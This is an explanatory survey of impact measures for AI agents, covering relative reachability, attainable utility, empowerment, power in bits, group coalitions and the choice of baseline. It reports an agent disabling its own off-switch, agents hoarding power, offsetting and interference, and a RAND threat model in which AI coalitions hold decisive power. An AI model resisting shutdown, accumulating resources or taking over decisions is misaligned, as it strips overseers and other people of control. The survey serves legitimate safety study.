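# Impact measures for AI agents: penalising total loss or net change in other agents' options

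## What is an impact measure, and why count other agents' options?

An impact measure is a number representing how much an AI agent's action has changed the world. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward, or set a limit on it, so that the agent does its task without damaging things its instructions didn't mention. Researchers have worked on such measures since about 2015. Early proposals counted changes in the physical state of the world. Later ones count options, meaning the things that someone could still bring about from the present situation. At first they counted the acting agent's own options, and more recent work counts those of the people and other agents around it.

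### The vase problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the field its standard example of a side effect, which is a change that an agent causes but its task did not call for. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the quickest route. The robot is rewarded only for moving the box, so breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A robot that has learned this task well will probably knock the vase over.

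A penalty for broken vases wouldn't stop the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and no designer can list every such accident in advance. Amodei and colleagues noted that this resembles the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research. A full description of an action has to include everything the action leaves unchanged, and there is no obvious point at which that list is complete.

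Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and designers usually get it roughly right because they built the agent for that task. The second covers how the agent should treat everything else, and it is harder to specify because it has to account for whatever might happen along the way. An impact measure is a rough substitute for this second part. It relies on the assumption that people have already arranged the world more or less to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than to help.

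### A few terms

Nearly all of this work uses the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. A *state* describes the agent's world at one moment, including where the robot, the box and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* takes the world from one state to the next, and chance may affect which state comes next. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designer uses to express success or failure. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

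Later rewards are usually *discounted*, meaning that each step of delay multiplies the reward by a factor a little below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. The *value function* for a given policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state onward. The optimal value function gives the same total for the best policy.

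Value functions can be used to measure lost options as well as to choose actions. Suppose a second goal gives a reward of 1 for getting flowers into the vase and 0 otherwise. The optimal value for that goal is well above zero while the vase is intact and drops to zero once it is broken, assuming nobody can mend it. The size of the drop measures the lost option, and many of the measures of ability build on this idea.

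### The general form of the penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalty in a form that covers most proposals:

reward the agent receives = task reward − penalty weight × impact

Impact here is how far the state that the agent has produced deviates from a *baseline*, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The baseline is a reference point for measuring change, not a standard of good work, so *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes it from the baselines that other researchers use to grade performance. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the agent needs a model of the world to predict an action's impact before taking it, a requirement that the formula leaves implicit.

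An impact measure subtracts a penalty for damage rather than forbidding it, because some tasks can't be done without irreversible effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A robot crossing a room, by contrast, can avoid breaking a vase by taking a few extra steps. Both breakages are irreversible, so a ban on making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette however much anybody wanted it. With a penalty, the robot can still make the omelette if the task reward is large enough.

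Suppose the detour around the vase reduces the robot's reward by 1 unit, making the omelette increases it by 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs has an impact of 0.2. With a penalty weight of 20, the penalty for each breakage is 4. The robot then walks around the vase, because 4 is more than 1, and makes the omelette, because 4 is less than 50. With a weight of 2, the penalty is only 0.4, and the robot breaks the vase. With a weight of 300, the penalty is 60, and the robot leaves the eggs alone. Any weight between 5 and 250 gives the behaviour the designer wanted in both cases.

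In practice nobody knows the range of good weights beforehand. Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP, said the default procedure is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent begins to do something useful. This works if the range is wide, but if it is narrow, a single reduction may skip it and turn an idle agent into a destructive one. She had found a reasonably wide range in a small simulated test with a box, but thought it unclear whether more complex settings would have one.

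### From changed things to lost options

The first measures treated impact as physical change. Amodei and colleagues first considered the simplest version, a penalty on the distance between the present state and the initial state, but rejected it because the agent would resist every change in the room, including changes that people make. Comparing the present state with what would have happened had the agent stayed passive avoids this problem. But the distance still depends on how the state is described. A spinning fan, for example, can be described as a constant feature of the room or as a change that never stops.

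Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a manuscript dated 2015, considered far more powerful systems. An AI told to filter spam could comply by shutting down the entire internet, and a list of prohibitions would have to grow with the AI's power. They gave the AI the objective U = u − μR, where u is the task, R is the impact and μ is the penalty weight. They also put an upper bound on u, so that even enormous success at the task could not outweigh an enormous impact. Their baseline was the world in which the AI had never been turned on.

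One of their proposals for R was to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The impact is then the largest difference between the probability of any combination of values with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. They hoped that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing at least some of the variables.

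It is hard to tell which changes are important by counting physical changes alone. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the orbits of the planets will shift within a billion years as a result. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein had themselves suggested taking a large set of utility functions (scores for how good an outcome is by some standard) and checking that the AI's presence makes little expected difference to any of them. If the set is wide enough, this measures how much a change matters to someone, rather than how much mass has moved.

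Krakovna and colleagues then measured impact by the options an action removes. Their measure compares the states the agent can reach after its action with those it could have reached from the baseline. Once the vase is broken, the agent can no longer reach any arrangement of the room that includes a whole vase. Breaking a hundred vases removes more options than breaking one, as it should, while a fan turning a little further removes almost none. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) extended the comparison from reaching states to earning reward, defining impact as the change in how well the agent could pursue each of a set of other goals.

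### Why options are attractive

A measure built on options seems to need very little knowledge of what people want. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a factory, where spilled paint hinders every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders production of everything it could have made. The designers' real goal is probably among those affected, even if they failed to write it down. So an agent that keeps many arbitrary goals achievable will often keep the right one achievable too.

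This is an empirical claim about how goals are correlated, and Turner and colleagues tested it in five grid worlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. They generated the extra goals at random, so the goals contained no information about vases, crates or people. As few as five random goals were enough to make the agent behave cautiously. In one of the five worlds, however, the version of the agent that had no model for looking ahead still disabled its own off-switch. The rooms were also an easy test of whether goals are correlated, because almost everything in a room of a few squares interferes with everything else.

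The case for counting options is, if anything, stronger when the goals belong to people. Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that human goals change and that observers cannot reliably infer them from behaviour. They therefore score a person by the ability to bring about any of a wide range of conditions that he or she might desire. The AI never has to guess which of these the person actually desires, but it does need a model of how people behave when they have a given goal.

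The measure is still not neutral about values. Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and wholly independent of human preferences, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. One of her examples was a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds unless the water is special in some way, in which case the loss may be serious. A measure that distinguishes every position of every molecule would register a loss either way, and one that distinguishes too little would register none. Somebody has to choose which states count as different and perhaps how much weight each option deserves. Those choices reflect values, though they require much less than a full account of what people want.

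### Why the agent's own options came first

The two measures just described count what the *acting agent* can still do, even though the penalty is supposed to protect others. Turner and colleagues focused on the agent because they saw reward design as a repeated exchange: the designers write a reward, watch the agent, notice a mistake and correct it. The correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked the equipment it needs for the corrected task, so the agent has to remain able to do something different later.

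Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other, still unknown, tasks in the same environment. If the robot has broken the vase, it cannot put flowers in it next week. Measuring the agent's own abilities is also more practical, because an agent can learn from experience what it is able to do, whereas it needs a model of others to estimate what they can do.

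Whose options a measure counts hardly matters for a broken vase, which is broken for everybody. It matters more when one party's use of something keeps others from using it. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) describe a workshop where an agent takes a tool from the shed and carries it around for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. The agent's own options are no worse, and perhaps better, but nobody else who needs the tool can finish a job. The researchers object that earlier work on side effects considered only the agent's own future abilities, and they propose adding the prospects of others to the agent's reward.

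In a sense this returned the field to where it began. Amodei and colleagues had already called avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the costs that one party's actions impose on others. They noted that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everybody likes.

AI assistants have made the problem less hypothetical. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) consider a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team unable to coordinate its work, and a coding assistant whose changes for one developer break the workflows of others. These colleagues are bystanders whom the assistant affects while working for someone else, usually without knowing their aims. Yang and colleagues trained simulated assistants to increase one user's influence over a grid world. A second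 person there lost influence in between 27 and 96 per cent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. This range is too wide to predict what would happen in real offices, but the results show that the harm can occur without hostile intent or an unusual layout.

### Losses and gains

An action can close some options and open others. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, a robot replaces a dish of sushi with a vase, so nobody can eat the sushi any more, but somebody can now arrange flowers. If an assistant books the last meeting room, its user can use the room and a colleague no longer can. The designer of an impact measure has to decide whether the new option makes up for the old one. A measure of total loss ignores the gain, while a measure of net change subtracts it from the loss.

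## How can another agent's ability to act be measured?

Researchers have proposed at least five ways to measure what someone can still do. An invented example makes them easier to compare. Mara works in a building with a corridor, a kitchen, an office and a workshop. She is standing in the corridor, one step from each of the three rooms. A delivery robot that works for someone else leaves a pallet in front of the workshop door. In the milder version, Mara can still reach the workshop through the yard, which takes three steps. In the harsher version, there is no yard and she cannot get in.

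### Reachable states

The simplest measure counts the states that someone can get to, and how quickly. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. The state one is already in scores 1, and a state one can never reach scores 0. With γ = 0.9, Mara's reachability is 1 for the corridor and 0.9 for each room. The detour through the yard lowers the workshop's score to 0.9³, or 0.729. Without the yard it is 0.

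*Relative reachability* turns these scores into an impact by averaging the drops over all states:

impact = (1 / number of states) × sum over states of max(R from the baseline − R now, 0)

If Mara's four places are the only states, the detour has an impact of 0.171 / 4, or about 0.04, and the blocked workshop has an impact of 0.9 / 4, or about 0.23. With γ = 1, delay no longer counts, so the detour has no impact and the blocked workshop has an impact of 0.25.

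The average over all states replaced an older test, which checked only whether the agent could get back to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two in a grid world where a box stands in the agent's way. If the agent pushes the box right, it can push it back later, but it ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. If it pushes the box down, the box is permanently stuck in a corner. The older test gives the maximum penalty in both cases. Agents trained with it took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner, whichever baseline the researchers used. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer route, because a box stuck in the corner makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable.

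Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge several shortcomings of their reachability measure. Every state has the same weight, so losing the workshop counts the same as losing any other state. The measure also considers only how long a journey takes, so a state one step away scores 0.9 even if taking that step is ruinous. And the exact calculation needs a score for every pair of states, which is 100 million pairs in a world with 10,000 states. They suggest using a sample of representative states and learning the weights from human feedback.

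### Attainable value over a set of goals

In *attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, each goal is a reward function, and Q(action) is the value of taking that action now and then pursuing the goal as well as possible. The penalty is

penalty(action) = sum over goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

The penalty uses absolute values, so a rise in attainable value counts as much as a fall. Turner and colleagues then divide the penalty by the sum of all the Q(doing nothing) values, because the units of reward are arbitrary. Relative reachability is nearly a special case, with one goal per state and a reward of 1 for reaching it, but it counts only falls.

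Suppose repairing a chair in the workshop is worth 10 to Mara, and crossing the yard is worth −5 because she gets soaked. Before the pallet arrives, the goal has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Afterwards, the repair is worth 7.29 and the soaking is worth 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, so the goal has a value of 2.79. The pallet has reduced the reachability of the workshop by 19 per cent and the value of the goal by 69 per cent.

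To get this extra information, somebody has to specify goals and assign numbers to them. When the goals belong to several people, the numbers also have to be comparable, or the person with the largest ones dominates the sum. Value also isn't quite the same as ability. If a courier always brings Mara a repaired chair, her goal of having one has a high value even though she does nothing to achieve it.

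### The AI agent's own options as a stand-in

Both formulas could score anyone's options, but as published they score the AI agent's own. In the example, they score the robot's access to the workshop rather than Mara's. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that set out attainable utility preservation, starts from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in "our ability to achieve our goals", where "we" are humanity. Because human abilities are complicated to formalise, the post explicitly uses the agent's own abilities as a proxy, and claims that this produces better behaviour.

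The claim about behaviour rests largely on two kinds of action, avoiding shutdown and acquiring power. An agent that has been switched off can attain nothing, so disabling the off-switch greatly changes its own abilities, though it may barely change Mara's. An agent that amasses money or machines becomes better at almost everything. This raises its own scores, so the change can be measured without modelling the people it took those resources from. The post supports this with a theorem that an agent cannot change how well it can pursue its own goal without also changing how well it could pursue at least one other goal.

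The theorem covers the set of all computable goals but guarantees a change in only one of them, of unknown size. It doesn't guarantee any change in the 30 random goals that Turner and colleagues used by default. Both kinds of action are gains for the agent, so the argument works only for a penalty that counts gains. A penalty that counts only losses in the agent's own options gives the agent no reason to refrain from hoarding.

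Using the AI's own abilities as a stand-in for other people's fails when the two differ, as when an agent carries a workshop tool around all day. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built a simulated workshop in which a single key opens the factory. An agent that keeps the key can still enter whenever it likes, but nobody else can make the products that need the factory. Differences in what people need are even harder to capture this way. A robot cook that leaves traces of peanut on a chopping board can still cook everything it could before, but a student with a severe peanut allergy can no longer use the kitchen.

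It also penalises harmless actions. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal harmed nobody but usually ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing for any of its other goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, and the net reward for success was 1 minus the penalty weight. With a weight above 1, the agent never finished.

The alternative is to directly measure other people's ability to act. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues measure it by attainable value. Their agent has a list of value functions that others might have, with a probability for each, and its reward includes the weighted average of the values these functions give the state it leaves behind. A more cautious version uses the lowest of those values. The agent doesn't need to know how many people there are, since each value function may represent a different person or a different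 guess about the same one. Another approach counts the states that someone else can reach. Yang and colleagues report that Franzmeyer and colleagues used it to train an assistant to increase the number of choices open to another agent.

### Skills that can still be started

A third measure counts skills. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, take the term "option" in its technical sense from reinforcement learning, where it means a packaged skill with three parts. The *initiation set* contains the states in which the skill can start, a policy describes how to carry it out, and a termination condition determines when it stops. The measure needs only the initiation set:

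score = sum over skills of P(skill) × (1 if the skill can start in the state the AI leaves behind, otherwise 0)

P(skill) is the probability that someone will try that skill next. If every skill is equally likely, the score is the share of skills that people can still start.

Their example is a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. Suppose the next student will make tea with probability 0.5, porridge with 0.3, fried eggs with 0.1 and toast with 0.1. If the robot uses up the milk and leaves the only pan burnt, the student can no longer make porridge or eggs, and the score falls from 1 to 0.6. The weight on this score determines how much of its own reward the robot will sacrifice to preserve the student's options. At a weight of 10, ignoring discounting, it will sacrifice up to 3 units to leave some milk and up to 1 unit to clean the pan.

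Being able to start a skill does not guarantee a good result. Two spoonfuls of milk may put the kitchen inside the initiation set for porridge, but the porridge will be poor. Alamdari and colleagues therefore give a second formula, which multiplies each term by the value of starting the skill from that state. Neither formula counts skills that are missing from the list. A student who has never cooked but might learn has no listed skills, so ruining the kitchen does not lower her score. The measure also applies only to the state in which the AI finishes its work, so a kitchen that was unusable all afternoon but clean by the evening scores 1.

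### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next. It is the *mutual information* between the actions A and a later state S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. If Mara has four equally likely outcomes, staying in the corridor or entering one of the three rooms, H(S) is 2 bits. Knowing her choice removes all the uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. When the pallet blocks the workshop completely, trying to go there leaves her in the corridor. The corridor then has a probability of one half and the other two rooms a quarter each, which gives 1.5 bits. If she ended up in a random place whatever she did, her empowerment would be 0.

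The original definition of empowerment takes the highest value over all the ways the person could choose her actions. For the blocked workshop, that is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Yang and colleagues use *effective empowerment*, which they compute from the policy the person actually follows. In their example, two people are locked in separate rooms and one of them has a key. They say that this person has more effective empowerment even if she chooses not to leave. That is true under the original definition, but in their formula for the effective version, a key that her policy never uses adds nothing. It therefore matters which of the two a study has computed.

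Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the actions are encoded. Suppose Mara's list of actions splits "enter the kitchen" into "enter by the left-hand door" and "enter by the right-hand door", and she picks each of her five actions equally often. Her effective empowerment drops from 2 to 1.92 bits, although she can still reach the same places.

Krakovna and colleagues raise the separate problem of substitution. If the workshop closes and a gym opens in its place, Mara still has four possible outcomes, so her empowerment is still 2 bits. A penalty on lost empowerment would be zero even if she had no use for a gym. Relative reachability would count the loss of the workshop.

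Empowerment can also fall while reachability stays the same. Suppose Mara has a switch that opens the workshop door. If she is equally likely to press it or not, her choice gives her 1 bit of empowerment over the door. An assistant then starts opening the door every morning, whether or not she presses the switch. The workshop is as reachable as before, but her empowerment over the door is now 0 because her choice no longer affects it.

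Reachability could still reflect Mara's loss here, because "door closed" is also a state and she can no longer bring it about. But it doesn't if the assistant both opens and closes the door on its own timetable. Both states then still occur sooner or later, so each has an undiscounted reachability of 1, even though the switch is still useless. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer empowerment, since people can keep access to a state even when that access depends entirely on others. Mara may not mind while the assistant keeps to its timetable, but if it stops, she can't open the door herself.

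Empowerment is impractical to compute exactly in large worlds, so Yang and colleagues estimated it by sampling possible futures, both in their experiments with bystanders and when training the assistants. Other researchers have estimated it for agents built on language models.

### Power in bits

Heitzig and Potham also measure ability in bits, but they object that empowerment has no clear connection to attaining goals. They define a goal as a set of states in which the person has what she wants. Her capability C for a goal is 1 if she is already in such a state. Otherwise it is

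C(now) = γ × expected value of C(next state)

and it is 0 if everything ends before she gets there. C is therefore a discounted probability of attaining the goal. Reachability assumes the best possible policy. C instead relies on a model of how the person would really go about it, including her mistakes and her expectations of others. Her power is then

power = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

with ζ greater than 1. If she can attain any one of k goals for sure and without delay, her power is log₂ k bits.

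The form of the equation follows from several requirements. For example, a goal that she has no chance of attaining must add nothing to her power. The equation uses a logarithm so that the powers someone has in two unconnected worlds add together. The condition on ζ comes from a preference for reliability, since a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

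Suppose Mara has four possible goals, each to be in one of the four places, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2. The sum is 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43, so her power is 1.78 bits. The detour reduces it to 1.66 bits and the blocked door to 1.39 bits.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 mainly for reasons of symmetry. In a single choice with k possible outcomes, each of which is a goal, a person who can pick any outcome has log₂ k bits of power, and a person who always gets the same outcome has 0. If the outcome is an even lottery that the person cannot influence, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Chance then determines the outcome as fully as the person did in the first case, so Heitzig and Potham want a score of −log₂ k, which requires ζ = 2. This argument appeals to neatness and relies on a simplified setting in which the starting state fulfils no goal. Under their general assumptions, some goal is always fulfilled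 already, and nobody's power can fall below 0.

The new measure can give a lower or a higher score than empowerment. With every door open, Mara has 1.78 bits of power but 2 bits of empowerment, because power discounts the step to each room. Power can be higher when her actions are unreliable. If she has one button for each of two outcomes, and each button works four times out of five and otherwise produces the other outcome, her empowerment is 0.28 bits. Without discounting, her power is 0.68 bits with ζ = 1 and 0.36 bits with ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham prove that with ζ = 1 power is never lower than empowerment in one-off choices like this, provided the person is perfectly rational. The proof doesn't extend to people who make mistakes, because mistakes reduce their power but don't change the original form of empowerment.

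For the timetabled door, power in bits gives nearly the same result as reachability. Mara's goals "door open" and "door closed" both come true before long whatever she does, so she scores close to 1 bit even with a dead switch. Goals that specify a time, such as "door open at noon", would reveal the loss, so the result depends on which goals are listed.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, since some goals come in many more variations than others. If the list divides "in the kitchen" into four separate spots, Mara loses 0.21 bits from the blocked workshop instead of 0.39, although nothing in the building has changed. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, but whoever decides how finely the model divides the world then faces the same choice. They also warn of wishful thinking, where an AI with an inaccurate but convenient model of people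 could credit them with abilities they don't have.

### Why a longer menu can mean less ability

Under the original definition of empowerment, more distinct choices always mean a higher score. This is doubtful for people who make mistakes, and Heitzig and Potham show why with a simple model. A person picks from a menu of k items, each leading to a different outcome. She is e^β times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other item, so a larger β means fewer mistakes. Her chance of getting what she wants is

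C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

which falls as the menu grows. Her power is log₂ k + ζ log₂ C. The first term rises with k and the second falls, and their sum is highest at

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3, she is about 20 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any other given item. For ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 items.

| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the wanted item | Power (ζ = 2) | Empowerment (original definition) |
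|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

A menu can become too long only if she both makes mistakes and prefers reliability. Without that preference (ζ = 1), her power would keep rising with the length of the menu, towards a ceiling of 4.33 bits. The best length depends heavily on how strong the preference is. With the "best" menu in the table, she gets the wrong item almost half the time. Raising ζ to 3 shortens the best menu to 9 or 10 items and raises her success rate to about 70 per cent.

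The model treats every wrong item as equally tempting, so it does not account for how a catalogue is organised, though 100 well-organised items may be easier to handle than 19 in random order. It is a mathematical model of an idealised chooser, and Heitzig and Potham did not test it on people. It still shows that two reasonable measures can move in opposite directions after the same change. In the model, an assistant that cuts the menu from 100 items to 19, and decides which 19 remain, raises the person's power by 0.89 bits, while the count of reachable states falls by 81.

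### Ability held by groups

The five measures mostly describe what individuals can do, and adding individuals' scores together raises questions of fairness. But some abilities belong only to groups. In a committee of five that decides by majority, one member's vote changes the result in only 6 of the 16 ways the other four can vote, while any three members who vote together always get their way. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define a group's power through its joint goals, but they do not develop the idea.

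Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse group ability using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Their report from the American research organisation RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, takes as its basic unit the *decisive coalition*, a group whose members settle the outcome whenever they agree. A coalition is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. The committee of five has 16 decisive coalitions, and the ten with three members are minimal.

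People can lose collective ability in several ways under this model. Automation may remove them from the decision, which Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement. If two of the five members lose their seats, any two of the remaining three can decide. AI systems may also become members. If two join the original five people, a majority is four, and there are 35 minimal coalitions. Only five of those consist entirely of people, whereas every minimal coalition did before the AI systems joined.

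The remaining route is agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but decides which alternatives reach the voters. Suppose it reduces 50 job applicants to a shortlist of three. Any three committee members can still choose who is appointed from the shortlist, but no coalition can appoint one of the other 47 applicants, and the members may not know who those applicants were. A count based on the voting rule alone would show no change.

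An AI can also influence what people want. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this can happen even when the system is truthful and does what its users intend. In their simulations, AI systems changed people's values drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. A measure with a fixed list of possible goals would give these people the same score before and after their values changed. The simulations show that the effect follows from their assumptions, not that it happens to real users.

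Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which there is a single minimal coalition and it is decisive for every choice. Who belongs to the coalition also matters, because a committee of five people that requires unanimity has just one minimal coalition too. The worrying case is a coalition of AI systems. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might be unable to reverse it. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

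For everyday monitoring he suggests simpler signs, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. These are trends across thousands of decisions, each of which may be sensible by itself. To use them as an impact measure, someone would have to work out how much one action by one AI contributes to the trend. The coalition counts do not give that figure when the action leaves the membership and the voting rule unchanged.

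## Compared with what is an option lost?

The size of a loss depends on the baseline it is measured against. Suppose the delivery robot leaves its pallet in front of Mara's workshop at half past four, blocking the only way in, and the landlord closes the workshop for good at five. At six she can't get in. Compared with that morning, she has lost the workshop, an impact of about 0.23 by the relative reachability score. But she has lost nothing compared with the same evening without the robot, because the landlord would have shut her out anyway. Each of the usual baselines gives the agent a reason to do something its designer didn't want.

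### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. It requires no guess about what would have happened without the agent, and it works well as long as only the agent changes the world. When other people also act, the agent is penalised for their changes too, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Researchers call this behaviour *interference*.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2018 paper with a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square further after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Agents penalised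 relative to the starting state, using either relative reachability or attainable utility, therefore took the dish off the belt. On a scale from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired one, they scored 0, which was worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use the starting state as the baseline in one version of their considerate agent. For each value function somebody might have, the agent gets credit for the final value or the starting value, whichever is lower, so it loses credit for making things worse but gains none for making them better. This baseline is less risky in their basic set-up, where the AI works alone and everyone else arrives after it has finished. But in a shared building, people use things up all day. An agent that protected Mara's options by this standard would have a reason to stop her eating the last yoghurt,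 because afterwards she could no longer eat it.

### The world in which the agent never acted

Another baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. In the experiment, every penalty with this baseline came close to the best possible score.

"Doing nothing" has two meanings here. Armstrong and Levinstein meant a world where nobody ever turned the AI on, while later experiments use a robot that is present but stands still. Lindner and colleagues point out that these can differ, since an agent's mere presence may affect its surroundings. For example, a motionless robot can still obstruct a narrow corridor.

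The characteristic failure appears when the belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had never acted, the vase would soon have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalised at every remaining step. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the 50, and puts the vase back on. Undoing one's own effects like this is called *offsetting*. If the penalty is 1 per step and 18 steps remain, the agent loses 18 by standing still, but only the first few steps' penalties by putting the vase back.

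A penalty on lost options applies even to a rescue, because it gives less weight to states that take longer to reach. While the vase stands on the floor, states with a broken vase are a little further off, because somebody would first have to break it. When Krakovna and colleagues ignored delay and counted only losses, the reachability agent left the vase on the floor, whereas every version that counted gains as impact put it back.

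Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to the task reward. Designers reward the agent when it completes the task but rarely reward all the consequences that made the task worth doing. The agent gets no reward for a vase that is still whole next week, so nothing outweighs the penalty for leaving it whole.

An agent may also offset a change long after making it. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can cause severe harm if people have since made decisions based on it. If the robot clears a storeroom and Mara moves her workbench in, refilling the room a month later leaves her worse off than if the robot had never cleared it.

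### Skipping only the present step

The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but skipped its latest one. The measure therefore penalises each change once, when the agent makes it. Once the vase is off the belt, the next baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The results for relative reachability, with delay counted and gains ignored, were as follows.

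| Baseline | The customer's sushi | The rescued vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes it away | Stays off the belt |
| Agent never acted | Agent leaves it alone | Agent puts it back |
| Agent skips the present step | Agent leaves it alone | Stays off the belt |

The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it avoids penalising the agent repeatedly for one action and gives no penalty for doing nothing.

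The stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in the last step, can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole after that step. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken whatever the agent did in the last step, so the baseline already includes the breakage. The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent simulates doing nothing from both the present state and the baseline state, then compares the two futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalised when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step, giving distant steps less weight.

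Even with rollouts, the agent has no reason to prevent damage for which it has already been penalised. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this in their 2020 paper with an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the penalty for the broken vase is 4, and closing the door takes time that reduces the agent's reward by 1. The rollout predicts the breakage as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent receives the penalty of 4 at that point. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove the penalty and would bring the total loss to 5, so the agent leaves the door open. With the never-acted baseline, the agent closes the door because it then loses 1 instead of 4.

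*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post by Victoria Krakovna under her forum name, describes an agent driving a car along a straight road, accelerating towards a red light and a pedestrian. The impact measure penalises the agent for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the default outcome is hitting the pedestrian, so braking would probably count as an impact.

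### Which effects should the agent undo?

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both offset something the agent did, but only closing the door is desirable. The agent opened the door as a means of getting to the shop, whereas keeping the vase whole was the purpose of the task. None of the three baselines includes information about which effects were the purpose. The never-acted baseline encourages the agent to undo both effects, while the stepwise baseline encourages it to undo neither.

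Vika proposes using the never-acted baseline and leaving the distinction to the task reward. The designer would reward the agent for every step in which the vase is whole, so the agent would lose reward by putting it back on the belt. Where this isn't feasible and rewards are rare, the designer could restart the never-acted comparison each time the agent receives a reward. The new baseline would then include the rescued vase but not the open door, because the agent hasn't yet received a reward when it leaves the house.

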